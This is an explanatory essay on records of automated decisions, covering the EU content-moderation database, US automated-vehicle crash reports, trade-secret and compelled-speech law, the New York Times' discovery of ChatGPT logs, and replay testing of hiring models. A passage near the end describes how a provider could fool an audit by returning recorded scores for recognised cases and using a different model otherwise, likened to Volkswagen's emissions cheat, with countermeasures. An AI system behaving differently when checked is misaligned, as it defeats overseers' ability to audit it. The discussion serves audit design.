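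A statement has 35 fields, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). The European Commission's *API and Schema* page lists them. Required fields include the restriction, the type of content, whether the platform considered the content illegal or against its rules, the facts the platform relied on, and a category such as "scams and/or fraud". Platforms also report whether software found the content and whether software made the decision. These last two fields would be useful in any log of AI decisions if everyone completed them the same way.

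The database has made new research possible. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that automation was associated with faster decisions. They thought that the database, despite its faults, could let more people take part in overseeing platforms. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, studied 3.52 billion statements and concluded that the database fell short of all three of its purposes: transparency, scrutiny of decisions, and monitoring the spread of illegal content. They attributed much of the failure to the database's design, which limited what anyone could learn from it from the start.

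### Reasons that explain very little

The law requires reasons to be as precise as reasonably possible, but, as *Towards More Granular Reasoning* points out, it sets no benchmark for precision. Each platform therefore decides how much to explain. Most statements cite only a breach of the platform's rules.

The categories don't help much. In *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), ITIF, an American technology think tank, asked the Commission to replace vague reasons such as "scope of platform service". That category is no longer on the Commission's list, but the most common one in September 2026, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", is hardly more informative.

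Platforms could use the free-text fields to make up for a vague category. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) checked 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked its work. But the result fits the complaints from larger studies.

Brandes also drew up ten questions that a reader would need answered to understand and challenge a decision. A reader could fully answer four of them from the database's fields. One that remained unanswered was whether anyone could derive the decision again from the record, so in software terms, the database doesn't support replay.

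### Two counts from the same platforms

The largest platforms must also publish regular reports with totals of their moderation decisions. The European Commission introduced a common template for these reports in July 2025, and its *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* says the reports' categories now match the database's. Analysts can therefore compare the reports with the database, much as reporters in Chicago compared stop forms with the dispatch log.

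Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for eight platforms and 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table shows decisions platforms made on their own initiative because content broke their rules. In principle, the two columns should agree.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
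|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The last five platforms in the table reported about 163 million more decisions in their own reports than in the database. Labelling could explain some of the difference. Snapchat, for example, filed 1.76 million statements about decisions that began with a user's notice, but counted only 2,961 such decisions in its report. Labelling can't explain most of Snapchat's gap, though, because it filed only 2.45 million statements in total.

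The two records disagree even though the same company writes both. Trujillo and colleagues don't say which count is right, since platforms may define a decision differently in each. They also point out that the comparison can't reveal a decision that a platform left out of both. Chicago's dispatch log was a better check because the police didn't keep it.

The entries about automation are no more reliable. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, yet reported making almost every decision on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. The Commission's figure of 43% is therefore probably too low, at least for some large platforms, and nobody can tell by how much.

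Some platforms also filed late, although the law requires them to file "without undue delay". LinkedIn typically sent its statements on the day of the decision, while the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. X sent no statements on 52 days of the half-year. A researcher following moderation during an election might not have had X's records until after the vote.

### The missing posts

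The database doesn't contain the restricted content, so an analyst can learn that a platform removed a video as hate speech on a certain day but can't watch the video to judge whether the platform was right. Researchers may be able to obtain such content through a separate procedure under the same law. The database also doesn't record whether the user appealed and won. Platforms publish totals for appeals, but nobody can connect those totals to individual decisions.

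The database also contains almost nothing about who posted the content, apart from an optional entry for whether the account was business or private, so analysts can't use it to compare racial groups. A post's language might serve as a rough substitute, for instance to check whether platforms remove more posts in Arabic than in German, but Papaevangelou and Votta list the lack of language data among the database's main limitations.

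Platforms file nothing about the posts they leave alone, so the database has no denominator either. Trujillo and colleagues calculated about 2.0 statements per active user for Pinterest, 0.95 for TikTok and 0.003 for X. These figures reflect how the platforms file more than how strictly they moderate. The user counts are also doubtful. YouTube claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Even after adding every Dutch business and a typical month's tourists, Trujillo and colleagues could account for only about 28.5 million.

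The Commission keeps the daily files online for 18 months, then moves them to its internal storage. Only totals stay public longer, for up to five years. Eighteen months is three times the AI Act's minimum for logs, but too short to compare one election with the next.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required the companies it names to report crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. Companies must report only crashes that are serious enough, not the thousands of decisions a car makes on every trip.

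Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash if the vehicle's automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within the 30 seconds before it. The company must report within five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report most lesser crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Failing to report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

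NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet with one row per report. Each row lists the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, and a written account of what happened. According to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, the agency removes personal details, including the exact day and part of the vehicle's identification number.

Companies may ask to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the vehicle was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the written account. NHTSA ruled in advance that nothing else on the form could be a business secret. This approach makes sense for any logging law because it settles most arguments about secrecy before companies file anything. But the three exceptions are among the fields an outside analyst would most want. Nobody outside can tell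 whether an update made the cars safer without the version number, and if the written account is withheld, a crash in which the automated car ran a red light may look much like one in which another driver did.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, sent in May 2026, argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential, but accepted that some technical specifications might deserve protection. A company can already bracket only the sensitive words in its written account, so NHTSA could enforce that distinction without changing the reporting form.

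### Crashes that the company never hears about

A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, meaning information from any source. Driverless taxis send their operators a great deal of data, so those companies usually learn of crashes quickly, but makers of privately owned cars may not. Consumer Reports describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars, but it had not designed its data collection system to transmit details of crashes.

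This rewards companies for knowing less. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one without them because it finds out about more. Consumer Reports wants the reporting duty to cover any company technically able to detect crashes. An AI logging law would need the same rule for outcomes, or a hiring company could avoid reporting bad results by never asking employers how its recommended candidates had done.

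In late 2024 Reuters reported that advisers to the incoming administration wanted to abolish the order, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. The agency kept it but, from June 2025, narrowed what companies must report, for instance by adding the damage threshold for minor crashes. A fall in reported crashes after that date might reflect the new rules rather than safer cars. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and in 2026 the agency was seeking to extend its approval to collect the data.

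### Why crash counts are not crash rates

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company's cars have 40 crashes in 10 million miles and another's have 10 crashes in 1 million miles. The first company has the lower crash rate, at 4 per million miles compared with 10, but the federal data would show only that it had more crashes.

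*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) rightly distinguishes surveillance from evaluation. Crash reports are useful for surveillance because they let the agency notice a worrying crash and investigate it, and a single report may be enough for that. They were never designed to show whether one company's cars are safer than another's, or safer than human drivers.

California's utilities regulator, which licenses driverless taxis, publishes the miles they drive in the state. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined that mileage with federal crash reports for San Francisco. Few other places have a similar source of mileage data.

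*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to estimate the miles driven in four cities by Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis. It started from two totals Waymo had published, 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. It then estimated the mileage for the months between Waymo's announcements and divided the miles among the cities, which gave about 116 million miles for the period of the crash data. For totals from 100 to 130 million miles, it calculated between 4.8 and 6.3 crashes per million miles. The crash count was the same throughout, so the whole range came from uncertainty about the mileage.

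Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers, which show its cars in far fewer injury crashes, also depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. Outsiders can look for the crashes in the federal data, but they have to rely on the company for most of the mileage.

A modest error in the mileage would not overturn a large difference. If a company reports 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers but has overstated its miles by 10%, the true reduction is 78%. Its cars would be no safer than human drivers only if they had driven just a fifth of the miles it claimed. Which human drivers to compare against is more open to argument, because city streets, freeways and quiet suburbs have different crash rates, and people don't report every minor crash to the police. Checking that choice would take Waymo's mileage by road type and time of day, which the federal order doesn't require either.

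### Comparison with traffic-stop data

The table compares the three mandates with the better state laws on traffic stops.

| | Traffic stops | US mortgages | EU content moderation | US automated-vehicle crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a record | An officer stops a driver | Someone applies for a loan, or a lender buys one | A platform restricts content or an account | A company learns of a serious enough crash |
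| Completeness | Varies; more than half of Chicago's stops in 2025 had no form | Covers all applications to larger lenders, but not people put off before applying | Several platforms' own reports contain far more decisions | Depends on how well the company monitors its vehicles |
| Outcomes | Contraband found, in some states | Approval or denial, but no repayment | No results of appeals | Injuries and damage |
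| Denominator | Recorded stops, for searches; outside estimates, for stops | Applications, for denials | None | None; mileage comes from companies or other regulators |
| Race of the person affected | Usually | Usually | Never | Never |
| Main things the public cannot see | Depends on the state; all record-level data in Pennsylvania | Credit score and the underwriting program's result | The content, and who posted it | Up to three fields that companies claim as secrets |

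Mortgage data have the best denominator because the applicant, not the lender, starts the record. A lender can't shrink the file by turning down fewer people or deciding that a denial doesn't count. The file still misses people whom a lender discouraged from applying, but regulators can look for signs of discouragement by comparing the lender's applications with its competitors'.

The moderation database is the most open of the four, and it can be because it contains so little about people. The mortgage file includes the applicant's race and would reveal far more if it also included the credit score, which is why the CFPB withholds the score.

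## What changes when the system is proprietary

Public agencies, like companies, keep some records from outsiders. California publishes its stop data without officers' badge numbers, which agencies can release only where other state law permits. Pennsylvania withholds all record-level data, and the Stanford team needed hundreds of public-records requests to build its archive. But a company has legal defences that a police department lacks. Its logs may also contain its customers' private words, and other companies may hold parts of the record. On the other hand, a company's model can be given the same case twice, which is impossible with an officer.

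### Legal power over a private company

Laws that require traffic-stop records mostly apply to public agencies, which can't object that the data are their private property. Anyone can request an agency's records under public-records law, subject to exemptions.

Public-records laws barely reach private companies. The Knight Institute's essay *Transparency's AI Problem* recounts that after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of requests for documents, but the records of its main contractor were off-limits. The same gap affects software that governments buy. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency "controls", and a vendor that licenses a program to an agency often keeps control of the code. The essay cites a study of 157 uses of AI by federal agencies, nearly half of which involved commercial vendors or partnerships with private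 firms.

Records that an agency does control may still be exempt from disclosure as trade secrets or confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper sought each store's food stamp sales. The Supreme Court held that such figures are exempt if the owner customarily keeps them private and gives them to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner doesn't have to show that publication would cause serious competitive harm. So a law that only requires companies to send decision records to a state office might leave those records secret.

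A legislature can avoid this by stating in the law which fields will be public, much as NHTSA did for its crash reports. Doing so also weakens the argument that disclosure takes a company's property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no such claim over data it submitted knowing the government might disclose them, but could have one over data it submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Notice isn't always enough, though. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the companies knew the rule when they chose to sell there.

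A log of who got an interview reveals much less about how a product works than a list of ingredients does. In 2025 another appeals court ordered the release of reports in which federal contractors had counted their employees by race, sex and type of job. The court found that these counts were not "commercial" information. That reasoning would help defend a law that required publishing results by group, but it would be less help to one that required publishing every input and score.

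### Secret formulas in court

The best-known American case on secret scoring is that of Eric Loomis, who was charged in 2013 over a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs because it considered the method a trade secret.

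In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal history used in his score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It ruled that a COMPAS score must not decide a sentence by itself, and that judges must receive written warnings about the program, including one about the program's secrecy. It did not order the company to reveal the score's weights.

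Loomis could check his own inputs for errors, but that wouldn't show him whether the program treated people like him worse than others. Journalists at ProPublica investigated that question the same year without seeing the formula. Through a public-records request, they got the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and then looked up who had been charged with new crimes. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people medium or high risk. The company replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, which was also roughly true. The two sides disagreed about which measure of fairness mattered, but both could use the same records because the deployer was a public body.

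In 2017 a federal judge was less willing to accept secrecy. Houston's schools had used a private company's formula to score teachers and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. The judge refused to throw out the teachers' claim that this denied them due process, because they had no way to verify their scores. Both cases involved a government decision, but someone rejected by a private employer generally can't make a constitutional due-process claim.

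European law gives secrecy less weight when the person affected by a decision wants it explained. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data produced the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed their result, which a replay can show.

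The AI Act is more cautious about the data regulators collect. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. They may demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Article 78 doesn't make every decision record a secret, but an official who wants to give a hiring company's logs to a university has to consider whether they contain trade secrets, and the company may object to their release.

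### The compelled-speech objection

American companies can also argue that a disclosure law forces them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large platforms to tell the attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how they dealt with each. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects in terms the state had chosen. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

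The ruling does not bar all compulsory reporting. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require businesses to state plain facts about their services, such as "scored 57, cut-off 60, rejected". A few weeks earlier, the same appeals court had ruled against another California law, which made online companies assess how their products might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the companies had to give opinions. Legislators often prefer such assessments to record-level data because they think assessments burden companies less. Under the reasoning in these two cases, however, requiring raw records may be safer in court.

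A field recording why an applicant was rejected is fairly safe from legal challenge if it lists the inputs that lowered the score, but much less safe if the employer must say whether the decision was "potentially discriminatory". A log of hiring or lending decisions would also be easier to defend than a log of a platform's choices about what its users see, because the Supreme Court treats some of those choices as the platform's own expression.

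### Could a rival copy the model from its records?

A trained model consists of code and a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into results. A decision record contains neither, but people can infer the weights from a large number of records, so companies have some reason to worry about copying.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and debts alone, and an outsider gets three rows of its log.

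| Applicant | Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | $10,000 | 60 |
| B | $50,000 | $10,000 | 65 |
| C | $40,000 | $20,000 | 52 |

B earns $10,000 more than A and scores five points more, so each $1,000 of income adds half a point. C owes $10,000 more than A and scores eight points less, so each $1,000 of debt costs 0.8 points. The outsider now has the whole formula:

score = 48 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debts (both in thousands of dollars)

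For a formula of this type with 200 inputs, 201 suitably varied rows are enough to recover it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) submitted their own inputs to online prediction services, including Amazon's, and reproduced some of the models almost perfectly. Large neural networks are too complicated to solve this way, but a rival can train a new model to imitate the recorded answers. The imitation may be good enough to sell even if it handles unusual cases poorly.

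However, to copy the lender's model, a rival needs the inputs alongside exact scores, which most tests for bias don't require. The outcome test needs only each person's group, the decision and whether the loan was repaid. A public file could therefore omit income and debts, and give scores in bands five points wide, without preventing that test. Analysts could still compare borrowers just above the cut-off, as long as one band starts at the cut-off. They could not check whether a difference in income explained a difference in approvals, so somebody should be able to see the inputs under stricter conditions.

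Access to the code can reveal faults that records would rarely show. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the machine used to test their breath. Experts examined the manufacturer's source code and found an error that could distort the result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The state's Supreme Court still accepted the machine, with conditions. The manufacturer had resisted the inspection, but the experts were able to find the fault without its code being published.

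### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Police records consist mostly of short codes, and so would a log of loan decisions. A chatbot's log contains whatever its users typed, which may include a medical complaint or a draft letter to a spouse. A copyright case in New York shows how hard it is to give outsiders such records.

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. In May 2024, the Times and other news publishers asked for logs that would show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI answered that it stored billions of conversations in compressed form and could not search them without decompressing every one. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and then agreed to 20 million. They chose the sample from a list that gave details such as dates but not the contents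 of the conversations.

The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) offered to search the 20 million conversations for terms connected with the publishers' articles and produce the matches. It cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations (200 to 1,200) were likely to be relevant. The rest belonged to people with no part in the dispute, who had asked about their immigration status or their finances. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, added that these users had no chance to defend themselves in court, while the publishers were keeping their own staff's logs private.

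Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She considered the users protected because OpenAI would first remove identifying details and a court order restricted what the recipients could do with the data. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026 (*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, National Law Review, 2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* notes that he rejected both the privacy argument and the proposal to search for matches. He agreed with Wang that conversations without any copied text could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission.

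That is the argument for logging the cases in which nothing happened. A file of matches would have shown the publishers that ChatGPT sometimes copied articles, but not how often. OpenAI later used the full sample itself when it said in an October 2026 brief, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The publishers could hardly have tested that figure if they had received only the conversations OpenAI chose.

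Removing names from free text doesn't reliably hide the writer. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters at the New York Times soon used searches about a town in Georgia and people who shared a surname to identify user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow who lived there. ChatGPT users often write far more about themselves than that. Unlike the people who read AOL's data, the publishers' lawyers and experts must follow a court order. The risk to users therefore depends much more on who receives the logs than on how well OpenAI edited them.

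Redacting the logs also gave OpenAI influence over what its opponents could find. Within two weeks of Stein's ruling, Wang called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo them and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). The publishers have since put the number of automated redactions at about 19 billion, according to a Russian technology site (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). That would be about 950 per conversation. The redactions reportedly covered the names of news outlets and reporters, which someone looking for copied articles would search for first.

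OpenAI then turned out to already have two other samples, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. Both predated a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce both samples, with users' identities removed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her finding that OpenAI's witness on the subject had not been properly prepared to testify.

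In July the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI had searched these samples while telling the court that such searches were extremely difficult. OpenAI denies hiding anything and says the publishers want conversations unrelated to the case. In November the court had not yet decided the main question, fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

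The case also exposed a conflict between record-keeping and users' right to delete. In May 2025 the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025) ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have erased, even where a user or a privacy law required their deletion. OpenAI fought the order and was later allowed to delete new conversations again. A logging law should settle this conflict in advance, for example by letting a company delete the text of an application after a year but requiring it to keep the score and the result.

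Lawsuits are a poor substitute for routine disclosure. Eighteen months passed between the publishers' request and the order to produce the sample, and the Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies. A rejected job applicant could not sustain a case like that. Removing private information from a hiring log would at least be easier, because most of the log's useful information is in separate fields, and an analyst can compare scores by sex without reading applicants' covering letters.

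### Versions, and who holds which part

An officer keeps the same badge number for years, and his habits probably change slowly. The provider of a hiring program can replace its model overnight in the middle of the year, and every employer that uses the program will start making different decisions the next morning.

| | Women passed | Men passed |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.1, January to June | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
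| Version 4.2, July to December | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Whole year | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 800 of 2,000 (40%) |

The annual totals look perfectly fair although neither version was. An analyst can see the problem only if each record includes the version.

A single version number may not be enough to identify an AI system. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) lists the components that affect a system's behaviour, including the underlying model and its version, the data used to adjust it, the tools it can call, the filters around it and the computers that host it. An employer that uses a language model to read CVs also gives it written instructions, and changing one sentence of them can change who gets an interview. The record should identify all of these, and can do so with a single code that points to a fuller description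 stored elsewhere.

These components often belong to different companies. In the warehouse example, the employer has the applications and knows whom it hired. The provider has the scoring program and its settings. If the program relies on a language model from a third company, that supplier has the weights and may have its own log of each request, though some business customers pay for arrangements under which the supplier keeps nothing. The employer may truthfully tell an investigator that the provider has the records, and the provider may say its contract with the supplier forbids sharing them.

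Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list inadequate logging and poorly documented data from outside vendors among the main obstacles to auditing AI. A law could reduce these obstacles by requiring each company to keep its own part of the record under a shared case number, and by making the employer responsible for buying only from companies that agree to do so. Public bodies can set the same requirements in their contracts without a new law. The Knight Institute essay recommends that governments make data-sharing a condition of buying AI systems. A city with a large contract to award has a good chance of getting suppliers to accept such terms, but a shop with 30 applicants a year has no chance, so private deployers need a rule that applies to their suppliers directly.

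Companies should also keep old versions of the model. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which costs about $4 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Running it again in three years is harder, since the surrounding software and hardware may have changed, but a company that has deleted the weights can't run it at all.

### Giving the same case to the model twice

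Before computers made hiring decisions, researchers tested employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 CVs, each randomly given a typically white or typically Black name. CVs with white names got replies 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with Black names. The experiment needed thousands of CVs because an employer who saw the same CV twice would not judge it afresh the second time. The result was an average across employers, and could not establish that any particular applicant had been rejected because of her name.

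With a stored model, an investigator can test how a detail of a case affects its score. The investigator first runs the original case unchanged, using the same version, settings and random draws. This should reproduce the recorded score. If it doesn't, something is missing from the record, and the investigator should find out what before going further. The investigator then changes one detail, runs the case again and compares the scores. For example, if an applicant scored 57 against a cut-off of 60, the investigator can check whether the change moves the score across the cut-off.

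| What the investigator changed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 | Rejected |
| First name, from a typically Black one to a typically white one | 57 | Rejected |
| Address, to a mostly white neighbourhood | 61 | Passed |
| A year's gap between jobs, removed | 63 | Passed |

Changing this applicant's name made no difference in this version of the program, but either changing her address or removing the gap between her jobs would have got her through. An investigator who tested only the name would have declared the program free of racial bias. The tests show what caused one person's rejection, which no stop record can do, but they don't settle whether the rejection was unlawful. The employer may have a good reason to consider a gap between jobs, and it will find the use of her address harder to explain.

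Changing one detail at a time can also miss causes that overlap. If a model rejects anyone who has either a career gap or a part-time job, an applicant with both will still be rejected when either one is removed, so neither seems to matter. Changing two details at a time solves this, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 20 details already make 190. Some changes also produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years' experience, and the model's response to them means little.

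Some models give varying answers to the same case, and their makers may not have saved the random draws that produced each answer. The investigator then has to run each version of the application many times and compare the averages. If scores typically vary by four points, detecting a difference of one point takes about 128 runs of each version. That many runs is practical with software, though it would not be with human recruiters.

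The investigator can also replay the entire log with the sex changed on all 4,000 applications and count how many results change. This would show directly how much the program relies on the sex entry. It would measure only the effect of that entry, so the investigator would still need the outcome test to find out whether the score underestimates women's ability. But replay doesn't require outcomes, so it works for rejected applicants, whom the outcome test can't cover.

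All this depends on testing the model that made the original decisions. Suppose a provider secretly substitutes a repaired version 4.3 for version 4.2. If the two versions agree on 95% of cases, replaying one case unchanged will probably not expose the switch, but if 60 are replayed, the chance that all of them match is under 5%. A more determined provider could evade this check by returning the recorded score for cases it recognised and using the repaired model for altered ones, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

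To rule that out, the provider could send a regulator a fingerprint of the weights when it first used each version, and the investigator could check that the stored model still matches it. A match would show that the stored model is the one the provider registered, but not that the provider used it for live decisions. Some processors can sign a statement of which program they ran. Ghanem and Al-Bander give records made this way their highest grade for integrity, and they grade logs under the provider's control much lower. They warn that even the highest grade doesn't guarantee that a record is complete. If the log saved only the first two pages of a five-page CV, its fingerprint would be valid but the replay could still be wrong. They therefore want each record to state what it leaves out.

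### Ways to let outsiders in

There are ways to share a log of hiring or lending decisions besides publishing all of it or showing it only to a regulator. The table compares five arrangements.

| Access | What it protects | Tests it permits | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public file without inputs, with scores in bands | The model, and most personal details | Outcome test; Gaebler and Goel's test; rough comparison near the cut-off | Replay; adjusting for applicants' qualifications |
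| Full records for approved researchers | Data from rivals and the public | All the statistical tests; matching against other records | Replay, unless they also get the model |
| Secure facility with the records and the model | Both, because only checked results leave | All of them, including replay | Checks by anyone not admitted |
| Queries that return only totals | Individual records and inputs | Tests that need only group totals; replay in bulk, if the system can run it | Study of single cases and small groups |
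| Regulator only | Nearly everything | All of them, if the regulator has the staff | Any independent check |

The EU already uses the second arrangement for the largest online platforms. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers apply to a national regulator, which can order a platform to give them data. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern risks that platforms pose to society in the EU, so they can't use this process to study an ordinary employer's hiring software.

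Article 40's treatment of trade secrets is worth copying. A platform has 15 days to object that a request would expose confidential information, and if it objects, it must propose another way of providing the data. If it could simply refuse, it would have a strong incentive to call its data secret. Because it has to suggest an alternative, it might offer scores grouped into bands or access in a secure room, so the researcher still gets something. The main drawback is that journalists without a research post don't qualify for access, even though journalists exposed the false race entries in Texas and the missing stops in Chicago.

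A secure facility gives researchers more access while relying less on trust. The US Census Bureau runs centres where approved researchers study confidential records on site, and staff check results before releasing them. A similar centre could hold a copy of the hiring program, so that researchers could run replays without being able to take the weights away. The centre would be expensive to run, and companies would have to deliver a working copy of each version. This may be impractical for a large language model that several suppliers operate together, and researchers might have to send their altered cases to the suppliers' computers instead.

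Systems that return only totals can still leak individual records. Suppose someone learns that the scores of 100 applicants add up to 6,000, and that the scores of everyone except Omar add up to 5,943. Omar's score must be 57. The usual defence is to add a small random error to each answer and limit the number of questions. If 300 of 1,500 women passed, an error of up to 10 people hardly matters, because the pass rate would still come out between 19.3% and 20.7%, but the same error would make the figures for an employer with 30 applicants useless.

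This arrangement suits software better than it suits police records, because software can rerun past decisions as well as count them. A researcher could have the system rerun 4,000 applications with the applicant's sex changed and report only how many results changed. She would never see an application, and the number would be of little use to a rival. But she would have to trust whoever ran the system, so a company should not be the only one running queries on its own log.

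Showing the records only to a regulator protects companies and applicants best, and is closest to Pennsylvania's rule for stop data. Verma and colleagues note that the public does not find companies' internal audits credible, partly because outsiders seldom see the results. A regulator is more independent than a company's own staff, but it may lack the time or interest to ask a particular question.

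The arrangements should probably be combined. A public file would let anyone notice that a lender approves few Black applicants whose score band is just above the cut-off, and a secure facility would let fewer people find out why. The law would have to guarantee that a suspicious pattern in the public file is sufficient reason to grant access to the secure facility. Otherwise the company could respond to every public finding by saying that fields missing from the file explain it, as mortgage lenders have done for more than 30 years.

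## Whether disclosure changes conduct, and who enforces it

Outsiders can publish evidence of unfair treatment that they find in records, but someone else has to stop it. The evidence that traffic-stop data laws change how police behave is weak. Reported stops have fallen sharply in several places, for reasons that are hard to separate, but officers' treatment of the drivers they stop has changed much less. States seldom punish agencies that fail to report, and New York City had similar trouble enforcing its requirement that employers publish tests of their hiring software.

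### California from 2019 to 2023

In March 2026 the Public Policy Institute of California published what it describes as the first research on whether racial disparities had narrowed under the state's stop-data law. It analysed 15.5 million stops by the 15 largest agencies: the highway patrol, eight police departments and six sheriff's departments. These agencies reported about a million (26%) fewer stops in 2023 than in 2019, and the police departments accounted for more than 60% of the drop. The gap between the police departments' stop rates for Black and white residents shrank by 57%, but the gap between Latino and white residents shrank by only 7%.

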